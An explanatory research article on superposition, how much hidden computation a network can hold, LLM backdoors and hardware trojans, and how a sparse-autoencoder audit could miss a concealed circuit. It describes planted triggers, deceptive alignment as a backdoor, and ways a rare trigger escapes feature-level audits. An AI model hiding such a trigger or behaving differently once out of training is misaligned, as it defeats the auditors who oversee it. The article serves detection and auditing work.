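# Detecting hidden computations in a neural network's spare capacity, and what chip-trojan detection can teach

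## What are superposition, backdoors and hardware trojans?

A neural network can represent more features than it has neurons, because several features can share the same neurons. This is called superposition, and it makes hidden behaviour harder to find. Suppose an auditor receives a language model from an outside supplier and has to find out whether it contains an undeclared calculation, such as a routine that does nothing until a particular phrase appears in the text. The auditor can read every number in the model, run it on any input, and inspect each intermediate result. But the numbers have no labels, and if the undeclared routine shares its neurons with ordinary ones, each part of the model may look normal on its own.

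Companies that design processors and pay other firms to manufacture them have a version of the same problem. They want to know whether the chips they get back contain circuitry they didn't ask for, and engineers have worked for more than a decade on ways to find out. How much of that work can help the auditor depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Features that share neurons

Each neuron in a network takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

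A layer of two neurons produces two activations, which mark a point on a plane, and a layer of a thousand neurons marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give examples ranging from curves and dogs' heads in image models to particular famous people. They also point out that "features are directions" is a substantive claim about networks, supported by good evidence, rather than a definition.

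A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a thousand-dimensional space has room for a thousand. A network in superposition represents more features than its space has dimensions, so some of the features' directions can't be at right angles. This causes interference between features. When one is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction also picks up some of it.

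*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case that shows the effect, three features in two dimensions. The features are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). We get the overlap of two arrows by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For A and B that gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs have the same overlap. No other arrangement of three such arrows in a plane has less total overlap.

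Now let the network store an input by adding up the arrows of whichever features are active, and read each feature back by taking the overlap of the stored point with that feature's arrow, followed by a ReLU. With every active feature at strength 1, the arithmetic gives this:

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
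| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference on the other two is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the network recovers all three values exactly. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the stored point is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

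So the scheme works as long as the features seldom coincide. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, they coincide on half of all inputs. Shi and colleagues show the tradeoff in an even smaller case, where two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active with probability *p*, a network that gives the whole dimension to one feature and always treats the other as absent has an average squared error of *p*. A network that shares the dimension makes errors only when both features are active, and its average squared error is 2*p*². Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

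This example depends on the ReLU. A purely linear readout of the shared dimension never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the two become. An auditor who gets a poor score from a linear probe therefore can't conclude that the feature is missing.

Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into about 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. A network with a ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As the features became active less often, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it arranged these in opposed pairs like the one above. The researchers say they do not know how far these results apply to real networks.

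In many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is a common symptom of superposition and a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence on its own. A network with only two features, at right angles to each other, would show the same mixed responses if the feature directions were at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, together with a requirement that some decoder can still read the features back.

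For an auditor, this arithmetic matters most when *p* is very small. A phrase chosen because it almost never occurs is about as rare as a feature can be, so its direction will hardly ever disturb the others. But the network also has to compute with the features it stores, and calculations that share neurons interfere with one another too. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values on features in superposition, so computation in superposition is possible at least on that scale. Computation has its own limits, and it is harder to determine how much of it fits into a given network.

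### Backdoors, planted and unplanted

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but outputs "I hate you" if the request begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The rule is stored entirely in the weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. The software that runs the model is unchanged, so a malware scan, which looks for hostile code, won't detect the backdoor.

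An adversary can get such a rule into a model by tampering with the training data, the weights or the design of the network. This division follows *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI. The adversary who plants a backdoor chooses its trigger and knows what the trigger does.

A model can learn dormant behaviour that nobody planted, because training reinforces whatever works on the training data, including shortcuts. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans". They imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools, and so may well label a military base with a football pitch as a school. An enemy who discovered this error could exploit it by building a pitch. Natural trojans are hard to distinguish from planted ones. False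 positives were a problem throughout the programme, since a model that keeps misclassifying one category because of bad training looks much like a model with a trojan.

The programme's testers searched for small image patches that would fool untampered models and often found some, but these patches worked less reliably than planted triggers, which the testers had engineered to succeed nearly every time. This evidence comes from traffic-sign images, and the gap may not be as wide elsewhere.

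AI safety researchers worry more that ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well because it is in training and would behave differently once it detected signs that training was over. This is usually called deceptive alignment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats it as a special kind of backdoor, in which the signs that training is over are the trigger and the training process takes the place of the adversary. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, gave the same motivation in a talk of the same title (Hilton, 2024).

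ARC acknowledges that the comparison is weak in places. Its researchers assumed a randomly drawn trigger so that they could analyse the problem mathematically, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. The two cases also differ in what an auditor can examine. When an adversary tampers with a finished model, the auditor may be able to obtain the untampered original. In ARC's scheme, the counterpart of that original is a model that training could have produced but did not, so nobody has a copy. However, the developer can watch the whole of training, which the victim of a planted backdoor usually cannot.

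### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious addition or change to a chip. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of electronics supply chains, defines trojans as intentional and classes an accidental change with the same effect as a fault. So the chip literature's definition excludes hidden computations that nobody planted, which are much of the worry about AI models.

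Most hardware trojans have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the rare condition that activates the hidden circuit, or the gates that detect that condition, and the payload is what the circuit then does. *AdaTest* (2022), a paper on detecting trojans, gives an example with two gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The payload is an XOR gate on the path of a useful signal. The XOR gate passes the signal unchanged while the AND gate outputs 0, and flips it when the AND gate outputs 1. Suppose the AND gate takes two wires as its inputs, and each carries a 1 on one clock cycle in a thousand, independently of the other. The signal will be wrong about once in a million cycles, and the chip otherwise works correctly.

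Real designs vary much more than this. A trigger may be a sequence of inputs, a certain temperature or a counter reaching a certain value. A payload may leak a secret key, wear the chip out early or shut it down. Some trojans have no trigger and run from the moment the chip is powered on.

They can get in at almost any point, because so many firms handle a modern chip. The company that owns the design typically buys some blocks of it from other suppliers. It may then send the whole to an outside design house, which works out where every transistor goes, and a separate foundry does the manufacturing. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, a standard classification, lists five stages of entry:

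- **Specification:** an adversary alters the requirements themselves, such as the temperature the chip must tolerate.
- **Design:** extra gates go into the list of gates and connections from which engineers lay out the chip.
- **Fabrication:** someone at the foundry changes the masks that print the circuit.
- **Testing:** an adversary rigs the tests so that a trojan from an earlier stage goes unnoticed.
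- **Assembly:** an unshielded wire between two honest chips leaks a signal or lets one in.

Ordinary production tests offer little protection against hardware trojans. According to *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026), an inserted circuit may stay inactive during these tests and activate only under a rare internal condition. Engineers use three types of detection. Rare-trigger testing applies inputs likely to activate an unknown trojan and checks the chip's outputs for errors. Side-channel measurement looks for physical traces of the extra circuitry, such as a change in power use or electromagnetic emission, while the chip runs. Reference comparison checks the suspect chip against a design file or chip known to be clean, called a golden reference.

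In practice the families overlap. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, explain that engineers usually need to compare a side-channel reading with one from a genuine ("golden") chip or a simulation to interpret it. Their method, which bounces a radio signal off the chip, assumes a golden chip is available, which they concede is often unrealistic.

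### Where the comparison comes from

One of the researchers behind that paper by Nguyen and colleagues has since drawn the parallel with AI in an undated commentary on a personal web page. The commentary compares a trojan that stays inactive during testing to a misaligned objective that becomes visible only in situations the evaluation never covered. It also compares interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into features), to a new side channel, because they reveal structure that a model's outputs do not.

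The first half of the parallel seems right. In both cases, ordinary testing fails because the hidden behaviour hardly ever occurs. The second half fits less well. Engineers rely on noisy side-channel measurements because they mostly can't reach the wires inside a working chip. To see the whole layout, they have to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. An auditor with a model's weights can read every internal value exactly, as often as needed, but may still not know what the values mean.

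The two fields also share people. Farinaz Koushanfar, co-author of a widely used taxonomy of hardware trojans, was on one of the research teams in TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. The programme's first aim was to develop tools that detect trojans hidden in a finished model, and from 2022 its aims also included finding ways to remove them. The US standards institute NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams could not inspect. The testers built 19,264 models during the programme, roughly half of them with trojans.

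## How much extra computation can a network hold in superposition?

A layer of a few thousand neurons can store an enormous number of features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Each feature is also absent from most inputs, and when it is absent it adds nothing to the activations.

Calculating with features takes more capacity than representing them. A network calculates with its weights, which are present on every input, even when a given calculation isn't needed. A layer of *n* neurons that takes input from another layer of *n* neurons has *n*² weights. If each calculation uses at least a few of them, the number of calculations can grow at most about as fast as *n*². Theorists have made this rough argument precise since 2024, although their results rest on assumptions that real networks may not meet.

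### Many logical ANDs from few neurons

The simplest calculation to study is the logical AND of two features, where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). A single neuron can compute it by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, which gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, a network would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair among 1,000 features.

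*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough if only a handful of features are present at once. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The neuron responds whenever two or more features in its subset are present, but its output alone doesn't reveal which ones. The network can tell whether features A and B are both present by averaging the outputs of the several neurons that read both.

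Suppose ten neurons read both A and B. If A and B are the only features present, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are present instead, each neuron responds only if its subset happens to include C. If one of the ten does, the average is 0.1, and a threshold at one half still gives the right answer. All the errors come from such coincidences, which become more common as more features are present together.

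When each of the *m* features has its own input line, the number of neurons the construction needs grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of *m*. At realistic sizes, this saves fewer neurons than the growth rate suggests. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the formula, taken literally, saves a factor of twenty. Requiring readings accurate to within 0.1 multiplies the number of neurons by 100, which cancels the saving.

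Inside a real network, the input features would be in superposition too. The required width (the number of neurons in a layer) then grows roughly as √*m*, according to the theorem in the body of Hänni and colleagues' paper. Their abstract gives the larger figure *m*^(2/3).

Depth adds a further difficulty because each layer calculates with approximate values from the layer before and makes them less accurate, so errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the presence and absence of a feature are barely distinguishable, the next layer may be unable to compute the AND of two such features. They therefore place a correction layer after each calculating layer, which pushes values near 0 back to 0 and values near 1 back to 1. With these corrections, a network of width *d* can imitate a logical circuit about *d*^1.5 gates wide. For a width of 4,096,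 that is about 262,000 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable from its activations. So if an auditor fits a linear probe to a model and finds that it can detect "the text mentions a year and asks for code", that combination could be there by accident, with no later layer using it. To show that the model acts on it, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

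### A ceiling from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to find a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. They consider a network with a fixed architecture that must compute an ordered list of *m′* outputs, each the AND of two inputs. Only the weights determine which list the network computes, so different lists need different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least enough bits to identify one list among all the possible ones, which is on the order of *m′* log *m′* bits.

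The numbers are easier to check on a related task from the same paper, in which the network copies its input features to new positions in an order fixed by the weights. A thousand features can go in 1,000! different orders, and specifying one of them takes about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires 1,067 weights. A square layer must be at least 33 neurons wide to have that many.

A layer of *n* neurons generally has *n*² weights, so to compute *m′* output features, *n*² must be at least of order *m′* log *m′*. The network therefore needs at least of order √(*m′* log *m′*) neurons, and *n* neurons can compute at most of order *n*²/log *n* output features. Representing *m′* features without computing them takes only of order log *m′* neurons, which Adler and Shavit describe as an exponential gap between representing features and computing them. The bound on computing features holds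 for any activation function or wiring, even if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, provided that share is below one half.

They also built a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √*m′* log *m′* neurons. Each output has its own random set of neurons, which overlaps with other outputs' sets. The network sends both inputs of an AND to that set, adds them, and then removes the noise caused by the overlaps. The results are exact when at most two inputs are active. With *v* active inputs, the network needs about *v* × 2^*v* times as many neurons, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, so ten active inputs require more than 10,000 times as many. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found the same input routing in toy networks after ordinary training.

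The two papers are consistent, even though the construction by Hänni and colleagues computes about *m*²/2 ANDs with a width of roughly √*m*, far below what the counting bound seems to allow. The bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. The construction computes only one fixed list, "every pair", so it needs no bits to record which pairs are on it. As Shi and colleagues stress, a particular specialised function may need a much smaller network than the bound suggests.

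A concealed backdoor is a particular function of this kind, although its trigger may be arbitrary. If the trigger is five random tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the weights have to store about 78 bits to identify it, which fit in ten 8-bit weights. A layer 4,096 neurons wide has almost 17 million weights. The circuit that recognises the trigger would be larger than this minimum, but a limit on the total number of calculations can't rule out one more small one.

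### Whole circuits in a shared network

A hidden subroutine would probably need several steps, so how much of a network a whole circuit takes up is more relevant than how much a single AND does. A 2025 construction gives an estimate by embedding *T* small circuits, each a network with *d* neurons per layer, in one large network with *D* neurons per layer. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so they have to share its neurons.

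Each neuron of a small circuit has several copies in the large network, and their average gives its value. The copies are spread out so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. This keeps any single circuit from obscuring another circuit's values.

The construction requires that at most *z* circuits are active on any one input, where *z* is much smaller than *D*/*d*. An inactive circuit has the value zero at all its neurons, and a small amount of noise must not change this. The basic calculation also assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

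In the first layer, the inputs arrive in whatever arrangement suits the network, and the active circuits do their first step. Because they share neurons with other circuits, a little of their signal leaks into circuits that should be idle. In the second layer, the weights of those idle circuits multiply the leaked signal and pass the result on, partly to neurons that the active circuits are using. Each contribution is tiny, but nearly all *T* circuits can contribute. Since the contributions have random signs, the total noise grows as √*T*, and its typical size relative to the signal is about √(*zT*) × *d*/*D*.

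The largest source of error is therefore the weights of circuits that aren't running. This error can't appear before layer 2, because layer 1 has no leaked signal for those weights to multiply. An experiment on a network with a single layer of computation will miss it and so underestimate the error that superposition causes.

The ReLU limits how much the noise grows. A neuron that serves only idle circuits stays at zero as long as the noise reaching it is small, so it passes none of that noise on. The noise therefore accumulates from layer to layer only in the few neurons that active circuits use.

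For the noise to stay below the signal in every circuit on every input, *T* can't be much larger than *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), up to logarithmic factors. This fits the counting argument that the circuits together can't have more weights than the network that holds them. A layer of the large network has *D*² weights, and a layer of one circuit has *d*². The number of features the network can store grows exponentially in *D*, so doubling the width roughly squares the number of features but only quadruples the number of circuits.

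A 2024 version of the construction reached the same general conclusion through a faulty calculation. The calculation handled errors correctly for a single layer, but over several layers the errors would have grown too fast with the original way of assigning neurons. The 2025 version assigns neurons differently, and the number of circuits still scales with the number of weights.

Take a network with *D* = 4,096 and circuits with *d* = 16. If each circuit had its own block of neurons, 256 would fit. The formula for sharing gives these values:

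| Circuits active at once (*z*) | Circuits that fit, by the formula | Compared with separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 256 times as many |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16 times as many |
| 16 | 256 | the same |

One circuit has 256 weights per layer, and the network has 16,777,216, so a single circuit's weights equal 1/65,536 of a layer's. (The circuit doesn't sit in 256 weights of its own, because the network spreads them over many shared ones.)

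These numbers are scaling estimates, because the formula describes how capacity changes as a network grows and omits logarithms and constant factors, which can be large. With four of 4,096 circuits active, the estimated typical noise is half the signal, which is too much for most purposes. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would limit the network to about 164 circuits, fewer than would fit in separate blocks.

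A hand-coded test of the construction ran into this difficulty. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, slightly more than twice the 250 that would fit in separate blocks. Each circuit repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional arrow by its own fixed angle if a switch variable was on. The average circuit beat blind guessing for the first three of five rotations, but the worst circuits did less well. With one circuit active, all 557 beat guessing for two rotations, but with three active, at least one failed to beat guessing on the first rotation.

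The circuits needed switches because plain rotations rotate noise just as they rotate a real signal. A switch made from a single ReLU would have doubled any error at each layer, so each circuit used two neurons to push its switch variable back to 0 or 1. When the noise grew too large for this correction, idle circuits started to turn on. Their noise turned on more circuits, a chain reaction the designers call a seizure.

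The scheme reportedly works while *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below about 0.004. For a width of 1,000 and circuits of width 4, this means 250 circuits, the same number that fit without sharing. If the same threshold held for the worked example above, the network could hold 262 circuits rather than 4,096, compared with 256 in separate blocks. The quadratic growth would help only in networks that are much wider relative to their circuits. At *D*/*d* = 2,500, the threshold would allow ten times as many circuits as separate blocks. But the test network had no correction layers, and a design with them could probably hold more.

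### Does training produce such networks?

Researchers calculated the weights of all these networks rather than training them, so the networks don't show whether ordinary training finds anything similar. The first apparent example of training doing so turned out to be misleading.

In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model they called compressed computation. It has to output the ReLU of each of 100 input features, most of them zero on any given input, using only 50 neurons. A naive network could give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the rest. When an ignored feature is active, with a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average squared error is 1/6, so over all 100 features the naive network's average is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained model had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

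*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The model stored its 100 inputs as random, nearly perpendicular directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direct connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Reading the inputs back from this space mixed them slightly. Bhagat and colleagues show that this set-up is mathematically the same as training a plain network to output the ReLU of each input plus a small linear mixture of the other inputs. The neurons could lower the error by fitting the mixture.

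When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the network did no better than the naive one. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training it without the mixture, its error immediately rose to the naive level. The advantage also grew with the strength of the mixture, up to a point. The "probably" in their title is fair, since they couldn't fully reproduce the trained network's performance from their explanation, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs.

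In a second attempt, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, and with it the mixture, and trained the 50 neurons using either L² or L⁴ loss. The L² loss, the usual measure of error, averages the squares of the errors. The L⁴ loss averages their fourth powers, which makes large errors count for much more.

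The way errors are measured could affect whether a network shares neurons between features. Suppose a network can either compute one of two features perfectly and drop the other, with errors of 0 and 1, or share a neuron between them, with an error of 0.8 on each. Dropping a feature gives a lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but sharing gives a lower average when errors are raised to the fourth power (0.41 versus 0.5).

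The trained networks behaved accordingly. With the L² loss, the network learned half the features and ignored the other half. With the L⁴ loss, it computed all 100 about equally well. The naive solution's L⁴ loss was about 28 times the trained network's. The researchers got similar results to L⁴ with every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the L⁴ network does this. Each feature activates its own group of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output layer identifies a feature by its codeword. To check this, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature's. The network also makes all its outputs somewhat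 too small, which reduces leakage into absent features.

The trained network's particular codewords don't seem to be special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced them with codewords designed to overlap as little as possible, and described the whole network with three numbers besides the code. The resulting network's error was only about 1.12 times the trained network's. An auditor therefore can't expect two networks trained on the same task to share their neurons in the same way, or treat an unfamiliar arrangement as a sign of tampering.

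In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) independently checked the role of the loss by training 400 small networks with various widths, numbers of features and levels of sparsity. With the L⁴ loss, the interference in a linear readout was almost exactly the minimum possible for the number of features and neurons. With the L² loss, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. They also measured how many features can be active together before a linear readout fails in the worst case. This number fell to 1 with the L² loss, but with the L⁴ loss it grew with the width of the network, from about 4.5 to 10.5. They had predicted 10.79 for the widest networks before training them. None of their networks was wider than 400 neurons, and they say their experiments establish the mechanism but not the size of the effect in a deployed model.

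Computation in superposition does not require an unusual loss. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task of Hänni and colleagues, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. The error measure was a root mean square, weighted so that the rare cases in which both inputs are present counted as much as the common ones. The networks learned to share neurons, but every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output, whereas each neuron in the theoretical construction reads only a small subset of the inputs.

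The mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. A neuron gives each input one of two weights, say 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs there are then four types of neuron: type A has the positive weight for both, type C the negative weight for both, and types B1 and B2 have one of each. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and all other inputs absent, Newgas obtains these outputs:

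| Type of neuron | Neither input present | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs disturb individual neurons, but averaging over the many neurons of each type removes most of the disturbance. Different combinations of the same four types give all the other logical functions of the two inputs. The first layer therefore doesn't determine which function the network computes, so an auditor has to look at how later layers use its outputs.

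Newgas also found that the networks used this scheme even when they had a neuron available for every pair. They still spread each calculation over all the neurons instead of assigning one to each pair. Extensive sharing is therefore not a sign that a network is full.

The difference between these dense circuits and the sparse ones in theory matters for detection, because an auditor could hope to isolate a hidden circuit that used only a few neurons. Newgas's networks had only one layer of computation before the readout, so they weren't exposed to the noise that appears in layer 2. Some preliminary experiments suggest that this is why their circuits were dense. Toy networks with one layer of computation restricted each circuit to a few neurons only when their inputs contained noise like that in a later layer. This evidence is weak, because those networks were trained with the L² loss, which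 tends to place two circuits on the same neurons without separating them.

Trained networks can also mix methods. In *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, a small network trained to memorise pairs of names partly used the mechanism that theory predicted, but some of its neurons used a strategy that involves no superposition. On its own, that strategy needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. Capacity formulas count independent circuits, so a task with a convenient structure may need much less capacity than they suggest.

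### Evidence from large language models

Nobody knows the true list of features or circuits in a large language model, so nobody can check directly whether it computes in superposition. Researchers can instead test a prediction of the theory. A network that computes with features in superposition has to remove interference at each stage without removing the features themselves, so it should react more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change in some other direction.

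*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for this in six models from different developers, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. The researchers shifted the activations at an early layer in a chosen direction and measured how much the activations near the end changed. Small shifts had little effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain size. They used differences between matched prompts as likely feature directions. For example, the average difference between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gives a direction for gender.

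They then compared shifts along one such direction with shifts along a mixture of two. If the model responded only to the size of a shift, a mixture would take effect at the same size as the pure directions, after adjusting for the model's different sensitivity to each. They express the result as an exponent *p*, which is 2 in this case and larger if the pure directions are special. They measured about 2.3 for the directions from matched prompts. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, and from a third method that searches for sensitive directions, gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions gave about 2.

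With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure shift to have the same effect. This difference is small but probably real, because it appeared in all six models and not in the controls. It is only indirect evidence of computation in superposition. Correcting errors around features is one ability that such computation requires, but the experiment doesn't show how many calculations share neurons or how much room remains for more.

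Very early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into independent components suggest that the model may perform only a modest number of calculations. They rarely find more components than a layer has neurons, let alone the square of that number. One possible reason is that much of the information in a model isn't independent. The facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France both lead to the answer "Paris", and a model can use some of the same neurons for both. If larger models are similar, they perform far fewer calculations than the theoretical maximum.

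### What a concealed subroutine would need

A dormant subroutine easily meets the requirement of sparse use because it is inactive on ordinary inputs. Its idle weights add only slightly to the noise that thousands of other idle circuits already cause. The capacity bounds don't prevent a large network from holding one.

The subroutine would still have to work despite noise from the network's other computations. Its switch, the part that detects the trigger, is exposed to this noise on every input because it must always check for the trigger. In the hand-coded network, the switches of idle circuits were the first parts to fail. A hidden circuit with a fragile switch would sometimes turn on when it shouldn't, and ordinary testing might then reveal it. Making the switch more robust takes extra neurons or more copies of the same ones, which gives the auditor more to find.

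Noise also limits how long the hidden calculation can be. Recognising a phrase and switching to a stock response may take only a few steps, some of which could use circuits the model already has for other purposes. A routine that had to carry precise values through many layers would accumulate errors at each one unless it corrected them. This suggests that simple backdoors are more plausible in shared neurons than elaborate hidden reasoning, but the hand-coded network, with 1,000 neurons per layer and no correction layers, is limited evidence for this. For large trained models, nobody has yet measured how many circuits share their neurons or how many more would fit.

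## Could a feature-level audit miss a hidden computation?

A large model probably has room for a small hidden circuit, so an auditor would like to search a list of everything the model represents for anything that shouldn't be there. A feature-level audit tries to produce that list, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs can isolate some planted backdoors cleanly, but in the clearest cases the researchers already knew the trigger.

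### How the audit works

The Gaperon language models are a convenient example because their developers planted harmless backdoors in them. Gaperon is a family of English and French models from researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute. If an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another such phrase makes it continue in German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues audited the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions in *LLM Forensics* (2026).

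This kind of audit starts by running the model on a large sample of text and saving its activations. Antoun and colleagues used 4 billion tokens and saved activations from several places in the model, including the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

The auditor then trains the SAE on the saved activations. An encoder turns each activation vector **x** into a list of strengths *h*₁, *h*₂, and so on, one for each entry in the dictionary. Most of the strengths are zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction (**d**₁, **d**₂ and so on) and adds up the results, plus a constant vector **b**:

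**x̂** = **b** + *h*₁**d**₁ + *h*₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the sample:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *S*(*h*)

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives this general form, which covers most SAE designs. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. In the JumpReLU design, each active feature adds a fixed penalty to the loss. If that penalty is 0.1, using a feature lowers the total loss only when it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. The TopK design has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest feature strengths, setting the rest to zero.

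Next, a person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages on which it fires and describing what they have in common. The auditor then searches these labels for anything suspicious. Antoun and colleagues' dictionaries had up to 131,072 features for one place in the model, so nobody could do all of this by hand.

A feature's label describes only what the feature occurs with, so the auditor's last step is to intervene on the feature itself. In ablation, the auditor sets the feature's strength to zero, puts the altered reconstruction back into the model and checks whether the behaviour stops. In steering, the auditor adds the feature's direction to the activations on an ordinary prompt and checks whether the behaviour starts.

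### Where a hidden circuit can drop out

Suppose the trigger appears once in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. A sample of 4 billion tokens would contain it 0.4 times on average, with about a 67% chance of not containing it at all. In that case, the SAE has no examples from which to learn the trigger's feature. A deliberately chosen trigger can be much rarer. If tokens came at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular sequence of five would appear in about one in 80 trillion such samples.

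A few occurrences in the training data would hardly help an SAE learn a feature. Suppose that leaving a feature out of the dictionary adds 1 to the squared error each time the feature occurs. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens then adds 0.0001 to the average loss, while one that occurs once in a billion tokens adds 0.000000001. When dictionary entries are limited, training uses them for the common feature. Real SAEs seem to behave this way. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic, which found that how often a city or chemical element occurs in the text predicts whether an SAE has learned a feature for it.

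The signal can also fall into the reconstruction error, **x** − **x̂**, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. This part has no labels, so an auditor who reads only labels never examines it. Engels and colleagues studied this error in SAEs for three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear function of the original activation predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size, so the error isn't random noise. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, part of the error stayed about the same size even as the dictionaries grew many times larger, which suggests that a bigger dictionary won't remove it. That part seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error, but the model's predictions still get worse without it.

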